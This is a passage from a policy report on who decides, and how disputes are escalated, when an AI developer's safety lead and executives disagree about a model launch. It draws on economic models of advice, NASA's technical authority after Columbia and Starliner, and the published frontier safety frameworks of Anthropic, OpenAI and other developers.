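| One week (b = 0.1) | 2 | Under 3 weeks, or over 3 | 1.8 weeks | 1 week |
| Three weeks (b = 0.3) | 1 | Nothing | 2.9 weeks | 3 weeks |

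If the safety lead wants a delay three weeks longer than the chief executive does, consultation is a formality. If the difference is a week or less, letting the safety lead set the delay serves the chief executive's own goals better than asking for advice, because an extra week of caution does less harm than the information lost in consultation.

These are the best results that cheap talk allows, but Wolitzky notes that the model always has another equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the chief executive ignores the safety lead, the safety lead has no reason to choose words carefully, and the chief executive then has no reason to listen. Both are worse off, because in this version of the model both do better when the chief executive learns more.

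### What makes advice more credible

The result changes if the chief executive can check the evidence. A safety lead who wants a delay has an incentive to show alarming results. If the chief executive knows that a test took place and the safety lead doesn't mention the result, the chief executive can infer that it was reassuring, so the safety lead gains nothing by hiding a reassuring result. But checkable evidence does not always settle the question. Larkfield's trial results can be checked, but the trial was too small to show whether the model is over the limit, so the chief executive would still have to rely on the safety lead's judgement.

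Repeated dealings help too, because a safety lead who exaggerates before every launch will lose influence. But concern for reputation can also silence an honest adviser. The economist Stephen Morris modeled an adviser who wants exactly what the decider wants but conveys no information if the fear of looking biased is strong enough. A safety lead who had asked for delays to Larkfield's last two models might play down a real danger in the next one to avoid looking biased toward delay.

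A chief executive can also consult more than one person. Lu (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several advisers and found that consulting people with small and opposite biases is desirable, although even they will not reveal everything. This supports hearing the safety lead and the commercial head together, if neither is too biased. For example, the chief executive would learn little from a commercial head who wanted to launch regardless of the test results.

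Outside testers are another source of advice. They don't earn a bonus for an early launch, but they depend on the developer for access to the model and enough time to test it.

### Short testing periods at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for work that would normally take several months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the six months of testing for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with the days allowed for a newer model, o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

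Testers tend to want more time, so complaints from unnamed testers should be discounted somewhat, as the decider does in Crawford and Sobel's model. A public statement from METR, an organisation that evaluated models for OpenAI, deserves more weight. According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR wrote that it had "relatively little time" to test o3, and less than it had for an earlier model, o1. OpenAI rejected claims that it was compromising on safety. In its account of external testing, OpenAI says it gave outside organisations early versions of models, including some with fewer safeguards, so that they could examine the underlying abilities. This is good access, but it doesn't address the complaint about time.

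Some dangers take time to find. Windows Central cites a person familiar with GPT-4's testing who said testers discovered dangerous abilities only two months into the process. Better tools can do the same work faster, so a shorter test is not always worse. But if testers in 2025 needed anywhere near that long, a few days would not have been enough.

Windows Central also describes an earlier report about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024. OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests, and a source told reporters, "We basically failed at the process." If this is right, OpenAI had in effect set the launch date before getting the safety team's advice. A duty to consult the team before setting the date would have addressed that problem directly, but a longer testing period alone might not have, because OpenAI could still have announced the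 launch before the tests ended. These accounts concern models from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how much time OpenAI's testers had in 2026.

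## The right to escalate to a common superior

If the commercial head rejects a safety lead's advice, an escalation right lets the safety lead take the decision to their common superior. At Larkfield, that would normally be the chief executive.

### The terms of an escalation rule

Anyone can take a complaint to a superior, so a written right to escalate is useful only if it settles details that people would otherwise argue about during a dispute, such as whether either executive can escalate alone or both must do so together, and whether escalation is optional. Larkfield could make escalation compulsory whenever a test's margin of error includes the limit in its framework, as happened in the biology trial. The safety lead would then not have to decide whether to start a conflict, and the chief executive would have no reason to see the referral as disloyal.

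The rule should also state whether the launch must wait while the superior considers the dispute. If the launch can go ahead, a chief executive who takes three weeks to answer has in effect approved a launch that was two weeks away. If it must wait, escalation works as a short veto, and a safety lead might escalate merely to gain time. A deadline for the superior, say five working days, limits the delay. If the safety lead has restricted a model that customers are already using, the restriction should stay in place during the appeal.

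The escalation route may end with the chief executive or continue to the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have published routes by which some safety concerns can reach their boards, and company officers may have a legal duty to report serious risks upward regardless of internal policy. A right to go past the chief executive matters most when the chief executive is pushing to launch, but using it then is also most dangerous for the safety lead's career.

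### Escalating together

Weiss and Hughes (2005), in *Want Collaboration?*, argued that companies cannot get departments to cooperate just by training people in teamwork, changing their incentives or reorganising. They argued that conflict will occur anyway, so companies should manage it. One of their recommendations is joint escalation, which requires people who can't agree to take the dispute up the management chain together.

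If the safety lead and the commercial head go to Larkfield's chief executive together, the chief executive gets both of their figures at once and each can answer the other. If they went separately, the safety lead could truthfully say that the model might add as much as 19 points to an untrained person's score, while the commercial head could truthfully say that the measured effect was 8 points and the limit is 10. Whoever went first would probably frame the question, and the other would spend the next meeting trying to correct it. Preparing for a joint meeting may also settle or narrow some disputes. The two might find that they agree about the trial and disagree only about whether the stronger safeguards can wait until after the launch.

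A rule that both executives must escalate together is easy to obstruct. As a launch approaches, the commercial head could be too busy to prepare. Either executive should therefore be free to escalate alone after, say, two days, as long as they send the other a copy of the complaint. The rule also doesn't suit accusations. A safety lead who believes someone altered the test results should not have to agree on the complaint's wording with that person's boss. Weiss and Hughes supported their advice with company examples, which show that this way of managing conflict can work but not how often it does.

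### Two lines of authority at NASA

NASA has one of the best-documented systems of joint escalation. It grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had struck the shuttle's wing during launch.

The shuttle programme had two lines of authority. The programme manager was responsible for cost, schedule and overall safety. Safety staff at NASA's field centres reported separately to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters. That office had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, so on paper NASA already had a form of joint approval.

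The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that NASA's safety reporting line depended in practice on the shuttle programme. The headquarters office set policy and gave advice but did not direct the safety staff at the centres. Programmes bought the services of those staff, so the shuttle programme paid the people who checked its work. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority and its own workforce. NASA created the office but gave it neither direct authority over safety work nor independent funding, and government auditors criticised the funding again in 1990.

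One official's job shows how dual reporting can fail. The head of the shuttle safety division at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme manager on safety, so he was reviewing his own work and none of his several superiors could get an independent opinion from him.

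The safety staff also lacked the means to investigate for themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority without real authority. They could approve the programme's analysis without checking it, or argue against it in meetings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the other side in those meetings almost always had more information.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers assessing the foam strike asked for images of the shuttle. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the damage. Worried engineers at two NASA centres emailed colleagues, but their emails never reached the managers running the mission. A damage briefing that took 40 minutes at one level was cut to three minutes at the next. The safety staff present were "largely silent". Many people disagreed with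 the programme's managers, but nobody took the issue to someone with authority over both reporting lines.

### The technical authority and its revision

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, and it alone could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. Until then, the shuttle programme had controlled its own waivers. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, objected that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Of 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

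The investigators took the idea partly from the US Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes, which keep technical decisions separate from budgets and schedules. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies launches for the US Air Force, reporting that 2.9% of launches failed when it was involved, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

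NASA changed its system of governance in 2005, and NASA (2013) traces both the technical authority and the protection of dissent to the Columbia investigation. NASA's later design was less strict than the investigators wanted. According to its *Technical Authority Process*, the programme or project manager sometimes concurs in the appointment of the engineering technical authority, who may also manage the project's systems engineering. NASA considered this compatible with the principle that people cannot grade their own work. An engineer inside a project knows more about it than an outsider, but a manager with a say in the appointment may prefer someone agreeable.

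Under its December 2023 governance policy, NASA (2023) has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health, all funded separately from the programmes they oversee. Before a safety risk is taken, the relevant technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, and the programme or operations manager must formally accept it. If people's lives are at stake, those taking the risk, or their representatives, must also agree. An AI developer could copy most of this, but it could hardly ask for the consent of everyone a model might harm.

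### How a dissent climbs

Under the same policy, anyone at NASA who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. A dissent needs a sound rationale and must be important enough for higher management to review. The technical authorities are responsible for guiding dissents through the process, as NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains.

At NASA, the dissenter first asks for a record of the disagreement. The two sides then jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation, and present their views together to the next level of management. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a dispute between people in separate lines rises to the next level in each line. For example, if a safety engineer and a project manager disagree about a valve, the engineer's superior in the safety line and the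 manager's superior in the programme line hear the dispute together. If they can't agree, it keeps rising in both lines until it reaches someone with authority over both. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal as far as the Administrator, the head of NASA. Managers who overrule a lower authority must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to those above.

The dispute moves up both reporting lines together, so a junior engineer doesn't have to face a senior programme manager without someone of similar rank from the engineer's own line. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* also encourages a written memo on the resolution, because writing tends to clarify the issue. The process includes no automatic halt, although a centre director can ask for a faster hearing. However, accepting a safety risk requires the technical authority's consent, so withholding it can still delay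 the decision.

Larkfield's safety lead and commercial head report directly to their common superior, the chief executive, so the procedure would help their staff more than it would help them. If a tester and a product manager disagreed about a result, the two executives would hear the dispute together before it reached the chief executive, and the safety lead would learn of it before the launch.

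### The test of Starliner

In a 2018 internal review of the technical authority, NASA decided to keep the structure but to publicise the escalation path, speed it up where appropriate and teach staff about their responsibility to raise dissent (*BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). Fifteen years after Columbia, NASA's leaders evidently thought that some staff didn't understand the procedure.

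A harder test came in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost five thrusters while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule docked after four of them recovered. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should return in it. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's return, another thruster failed, leaving a single backup whose loss would have killed anyone on board.

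The first official assessment came from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress. Its report on 2024 commended NASA's handling of the mission (Tribou, *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). A NASA investigation published in February 2026 was much harsher. According to its account of the weeks in orbit, reproduced in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), staff thought that leaders of the commercial crew programme, which managed the Starliner contract, had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored, and NASA's governance bodies had to intervene to get more analysis before the final decision.

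The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes another reversal of the burden of proof, in which staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator after the mission, blamed weak engagement by senior leaders, including the Administrator at the time.

The two verdicts are compatible. NASA kept the astronauts off a capsule that many of its own people doubted, so the disagreement had an effect. But someone higher up had to intervene, and by then some people had apparently stopped trying.

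Starliner also showed that a right to challenge a decision is of little use before anyone has formally made one. In August 2024, amid rumours of formal dissents, The Space Review reported that NASA officials said they had reached no consensus on what to do, so there was nothing yet to dissent from. The mission's management meetings had no published agenda, and people felt they had to attend every one in case it was the one that mattered. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, argued that formally declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide.

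An AI launch could drift in the same way if people began treating a planning date as a promise before anyone asked for a decision. Larkfield could let either executive escalate proposed dates and failures to decide, as well as final decisions.

### When the safety lead stays silent

A safety lead who doubts that escalating will work can reasonably decide not to try. Let q be the chance that the superior will agree with the safety lead, V how much the safety lead values stopping the release, and c the personal harm from escalating, including lost goodwill and career damage. The safety lead escalates when qV > c.

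Suppose V is 100 and c is 15. If q is 0.3, escalating is worth 30, which is more than c, so the safety lead speaks. If q is 0.1, it is worth only 10, and the safety lead stays silent. The AI model is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the expected response has changed. This is a crude account of motive, because someone who expected deaths might speak whatever the consequences. But it explains how a conscientious person can come to keep quiet about a serious doubt.

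A superior who hears no disputes therefore cannot tell whether the safety lead agrees or has given up on escalating. Suppose the safety lead has a serious objection to one launch in five. If q is 0.3, silence means there is no serious objection. If q is 0.1, the safety lead is silent before every launch, and the chance of a hidden objection is still 20%. A chief executive who thinks these two cases equally likely should, on hearing nothing, put the chance of a serious objection at about 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9).

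A safety lead who stops escalating may also never start again. For example, suppose a safety lead estimates q from past results and has won one dispute out of three. After four more defeats, the record is one in seven, or about 0.14, just below the 0.15 needed to make escalation worthwhile. The safety lead then stops escalating and gets no new evidence, so they would have no way of finding out if the chief executive later became more willing to listen.

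The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that the Navy's reactor programme required management to carry out the critical examination itself when nobody offered a minority opinion. Larkfield's chief executive could ask the safety lead before each launch for the strongest case against it. Answering a question loses the safety lead less goodwill than volunteering an objection, so asking lowers c. Compulsory escalation has a similar effect. General encouragement to speak up may do less. NASA's safety chief spoke publicly during the Starliner dispute about "combating organizational silence", but investigators still found silence afterwards.

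Making escalation very easy would create a different problem. If c were 1 and q were 0.3, the safety lead would escalate any dispute worth more than about 3.3, and Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior would lose control of important decisions. Having to prepare a joint statement is a useful deterrent because it takes about the same effort for a trivial dispute as for a serious one. Fear of punishment is probably strongest before the most valuable launches, which makes it a bad deterrent.

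### A superior with a commercial stake

The main weakness of escalation is that the common superior may also be responsible for revenue, as Larkfield's chief executive is. Better evidence may not solve this. Suppose a six-week delay would cost Larkfield $30 million, and the chief executive accepts the safety lead's estimate that launching now carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, more than three times the cost of the delay. But if Larkfield could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $10 million. A chief executive who considered only the company's money would therefore launch despite accepting the safety lead's estimate. Real chief executives care about more than the company's money, but this incentive still pushes them toward launching.

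NASA has a version of this problem even though it has no shareholders. Witnesses in the Starliner investigation believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if the capsule flew. The investigators also identified the programme's goal of having two successful suppliers as a root cause, because it led managers to accept more risk.

Under NASA's 2023 policy, the associate administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant, oversaw both the technical authorities and the directorates that run missions. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reports that since May 2026 the mission directorates have answered directly to the Administrator, and the associate administrator has also become chief engineer. Unless NASA has changed the other reporting lines too, only the Administrator is now above both sides of an engineering dispute. Administrator Isaacman said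 the reorganisation was meant to "accelerate mission delivery", so the person with the final say in a dispute about delay has publicly committed himself to speed. According to NASA, the safety panel named technical authority in its 2025 report as one of the areas behind the agency's biggest challenges.

A company can reduce its dependence on the chief executive in several ways, and the table compares three of them.

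| Remedy | When directors learn of a dispute | Whether they can stop the launch | Risk to the safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee hears appeals | Before the launch | Yes, if the committee has that power | High, because the appeal openly challenges the chief executive |
| The safety lead meets directors without the chief executive | At the next meeting | Only if the meeting comes in time | Low, if the meetings are routine |
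| The company sends the board a log of disputes | When the log arrives, perhaps each quarter | Usually not | Low, if someone else enters every dispute |

Only the committee is likely to help Larkfield two weeks before a launch, but its existence could also affect disputes that never reach it. Suppose the chief executive has a 10% chance of agreeing with the safety lead, and V and c are still 100 and 15. Without a right of appeal, raising the matter is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the safety lead stays silent. Suppose instead that the safety lead can appeal a refusal to a committee, which would side with the safety lead 40% of the time, and that appealing has a further cost of 25. The appeal is worth 40 − 25 = 15. Raising the matter with the chief executive is then worth 10 + (0.9 × 15) − 15 = 8.5, so the safety lead raises it. The chief executive may also compromise to avoid the appeal.

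But if going over the chief executive's head carried a penalty of 35, the appeal would be worth only 5 and raising the matter would be worth −0.5, so the safety lead would say nothing even to the chief executive. A committee could therefore be sympathetic, have full power to stop launches and still hear no cases. Automatic referral would help, for example by sending the committee every launch that the safety lead has refused to support. The appeal would then be routine and look less like a personal attack.

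A committee's part-time members may want the launch themselves, and they can't judge a biology trial from a two-page summary. They need the joint statement, access to the people who ran the test and perhaps an outside expert who doesn't depend on the chief executive for work. They also need to be reachable within the five days, so a committee that meets four times a year needs rules that allow urgent meetings.

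Private meetings are better suited to problems that build up slowly, such as a shrinking testing budget or a chief executive who punishes objections. They should take place on a fixed schedule, because requesting one alerts the chief executive. Directors should ask about disputes that the safety lead decided not to raise, because no formal procedure records them.

A log of disputes lets directors see patterns that they would miss in a single case. If the chief executive has sided with the commercial head in all of the last 12 disputes, directors can ask whether the safety lead was wrong every time. Directors should also question an empty log, particularly at a company that has launched several powerful models in a year. The log should include disputes that the two executives settled or withdrew, and someone other than the chief executive should keep it. Otherwise, the easiest way to improve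 the record would be to persuade people that their disagreement was never a formal dispute.

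## What AI developers' published rules provide

Frontier safety frameworks are the main public record of who holds these powers. They have also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Most developers describe their tests and safeguards at length, but they give release decisions only a few sentences and write even less about what happens when the decision-makers disagree.

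### Joint approval at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In it, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, which this report calls the safety lead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It kept the officer role but no longer promises to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do.

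Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's specialists draft it, and other staff look for weaknesses. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

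This looks like joint approval, but Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree. Perhaps either can block approval, or perhaps the chief executive prevails as the more senior. The officer's other duties support the first reading, since they include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions and making judgement calls on what the policy means. An officer who refused to approve a report could therefore also rule that the refusal was final. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them, so the officer may be as easy to replace as Larkfield's safety lead.

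The scope of the joint decision is also unclear, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not specify who approves the analysis. The policy requires no new analysis for a smaller improvement. If Larkfield had the same rules and had finished its last report two months before the launch, the safety lead's power over the new model would come mainly from the duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions, and the two executives could disagree about whether this decision was relevant.

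The policy is weaker still for models that only Anthropic's own staff use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed before. Its next Risk Report must also discuss whether the internal deployments made since the previous report were reasonable. In practice the company does more, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how it reviews models before internal deployment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

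The officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This duty is less noticeable than others but may be among the most useful. Larkfield's dispute was hard to settle partly because customers had already planned around the release date. An officer who sees a large contract before anyone signs it can object to a promised date while the date is still easy to move. The policy does not give the commercial side a matching right to be heard before the officer delays something.

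In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than a hired compliance officer, and a scientist of his standing can read the test results himself, which gives him real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But a chief science officer shares responsibility for building the models, which would put him at least partly in the first line of the three lines model, and he may want a model to succeed almost as much as the chief executive does. He and the chief executive also read the same draft and the same criticism of it, so their errors are likely to be correlated, which weakens the second approval.

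### When the board and the trust must agree

After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the officer promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the directors. Including the criticism is valuable because it lets directors see what staff doubted without waiting for anyone to complain. But the directors receive the report and criticism after the decision, and the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their response.

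Anthropic's procedure changes if a report relies heavily on "marginal risk" to argue for going ahead. The report would then need explicit approval from both the board and the trust. This kind of argument compares a developer's models with those that other developers already offer. Suppose a competitor's model already raises an untrained person's score on Larkfield's biology test by 7 points, and Larkfield's model raises it by 8. Larkfield's commercial head could argue that its model adds only one point to a danger that exists anyway.

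There are good reasons to require more approvals here. Even if the argument is correct each time a developer makes it, total risk can rise because every developer can point to the others. The argument is also most tempting under competitive pressure, when a chief executive is least neutral. Requiring the trust's approval brings in people who do not run the business.

The weak point is that the policy does not say who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major" role. That decision presumably falls to the officer, who interprets the policy. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a vote could ask for a report that describes the absolute risk as low and mentions competitors only in passing. Berg's bank had the same problem with loan officers who altered applications to avoid a risk manager's review.

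Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, considers these approvals among the most important parts of the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes them as veto points for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust. That seems to overstate the power of the board and the trust, which have to approve a report only in marginal-risk cases. It is harder to answer his broader criticism that, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, it is a plan outsiders have to take on trust.

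Anthropic changes the policy often, and issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so a chief executive cannot formally rewrite the policy alone. According to Anthropic's (2026) record of updates, the April revision allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the complete text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Some of the information is sensitive enough to justify this, but fewer people can now notice if a redaction hides something important.

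Outside review is compulsory when the trust requests it. It is also compulsory when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version redacts information that matters to the overall level of risk. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are that serious. This is the clearest power that the officer can use alone. It is well designed, because one worried person can bring in outsiders without first persuading the chief executive.

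The outside review may come too late to affect a launch. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could arrive about five weeks after the directors first saw the report, and the chief executive and the officer will have approved it before that. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

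A chief executive can also be the cautious one, although all these rules exist to restrain a company that wants to move too fast. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he wrote that the delays were costly and described the extra six weeks as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. He also announced an automatic 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to do research on future ones, which, like compulsory escalation, does not depend on anyone's willingness to start a conflict.

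In April, Anthropic clarified that it may pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it, but it did not say who may order a pause. The chief executive made the November announcement, and it remains unclear whether the officer could have ordered the same six-week pause over the chief executive's objection.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic also has a channel for staff to report that the company has broken its own policy. The channel is a safeguard against both the officer and the chief executive, because either might have broken the policy.

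An Anthropic employee described the channel in a public online discussion in 2024. Anonymous reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Sam McCandlish. Anyone who did not trust him with a report could send it to the board, where Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, was responsible for such reports. Another participant objected that staff with a concern about the chief executive would want to reach a director other than the two Amodeis. The employee thought that either sibling would give colleagues a fair hearing, but accepted that it could be uncomfortable to complain anonymously to one about the other, and offered to suggest adding another director.

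Anthropic published the policy behind the channel in December 2025, and it still had the same problem. Reports went to the officer, and reports about the officer went to the president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies. AIWI also noted that the channel covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct, including violations of law, under unpublished policies. Even so, Anthropic was only the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI in October 2024.

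Anthropic widened the reporting channel in February 2026 and published the change in March. It also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under the July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff must have a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

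This is an improvement, but it does not fully answer the objection from 2024. The director who receives a report about the officer need not be independent of the chief executive, so Anthropic could meet the requirement by naming Daniela Amodei again, as long as she is a director. The policy has no special rule for reports about the chief executive, which could go to the officer, who makes decisions with him, or to another executive, who may well work for him. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, lists other possible recipients, including an ombudsperson, an outside third party and a regulator.

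Who receives a report matters because people who report problems can face retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, showing that about 75% of the people behind successful cases in 2021 had first reported the problem inside their company, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison. If they described the same group, people who went to their employer first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not (95/75 divided by 5/25). Part of that difference must arise because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

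The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. These updates and notices resemble the log of disputes that Larkfield might send to its directors, but they would omit the most important kind of dispute. If the officer objects to a launch, the chief executive persuades or overrules him, and everyone follows the procedure, there is no breach of the policy to report.

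### Advice and reversal at OpenAI

OpenAI gives its internal reviewers less formal power than Anthropic gives the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence about a model's most serious risks and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to deploy the model and whether to accept the residual risk.

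OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by prolonging its review, and that the company's leaders can decide without its participation. The group therefore lacks a full right to be consulted. The rule prevents the stalling that critics of a veto worry about, but it also allows a chief executive in a hurry to skip the group's advice. A deadline for the group's review would also have prevented stalling, while still guaranteeing that leaders heard its advice before deciding.

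The chief executive also appoints the group's members, which threatens its independence. In Crawford and Sobel's model, he would learn more from advisers who are about as cautious as he is. But such advisers will also object less often, and if he is too willing to take risks, they may be too.

OpenAI's main counterweight is its board, which is above the chief executive. The framework allows the board to reverse a decision or require a different course of action, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the terms Delaware's attorney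 general announced, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

That last provision would let a committee with OpenAI's powers stop the Larkfield launch, even though the measured result was under the limit, if it judged that 30 volunteers were too few to justify confidence.

The committee's power is a veto, so its members have to hear about a problem in time to use it, and much of their information comes from the executives whose decisions they are reviewing. Its chair in 2025, Zico Kolter, was a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so he could follow technical arguments. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the committee uses its power, because its proceedings are confidential. For that reason, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to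 one. Even if the public knew that the committee had never intervened, they could not tell whether the company was being careful or the committee was failing to notice problems.

Neither the Safety Advisory Group nor its chair has a stated right to take a rejected recommendation to the committee. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns, but a chief executive who hears the group's advice and rejects it has not violated the framework. The division of powers described here comes from OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 documents, which predate its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework.

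### Councils and executives elsewhere

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold requires a response plan. One or more corporate bodies review and approve the plan, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework has no rule for which of them prevails if they disagree. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the framework's pre-release reviews to cover some large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

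Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff send them the test results and a recommendation, in which they must argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. The people who decide are therefore responsible for governance rather than the product, which is unusual among these developers. Microsoft also places the framework under its internal auditors and board, and lets staff report concerns anonymously. This is close to the three lines model, probably because Microsoft was a large listed company with auditors long before it had a frontier safety framework.

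Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, is vaguer. Research and product teams review the residual risk, with other specialists as needed, and a "leadership team" can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. An outsider cannot tell whether anyone on that team is responsible for safety. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said it intended to name an owner for each major type of risk. This would make clear who is accountable, but xAI did not explain whether an owner could stop a release.

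The table compares the six developers. All the rows except Anthropic's describe documents from 2025 or earlier.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | How insiders can object | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, with criticism from other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can report breaches; no stated appeal if the two deciders disagree | The board and the trust, which must both approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
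| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Staff can report violations; no stated appeal for the group | The board can reverse a decision; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the response plan | One or more of several councils | No stated appeal | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Staff can report concerns | The board and internal auditors oversee the process |
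| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No stated appeal | Not stated |
| xAI | Planned owners for each type of risk | Not stated | Staff can raise concerns with government agencies | Not stated |

Someone may still hold a power listed as "Not stated". A company's board can normally overrule its executives, and a dissatisfied council member at Google DeepMind can presumably speak to someone more senior. But a safety lead who relied on an unwritten power would have to prove during the dispute that it existed, when the other side would have reason to deny it.

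### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

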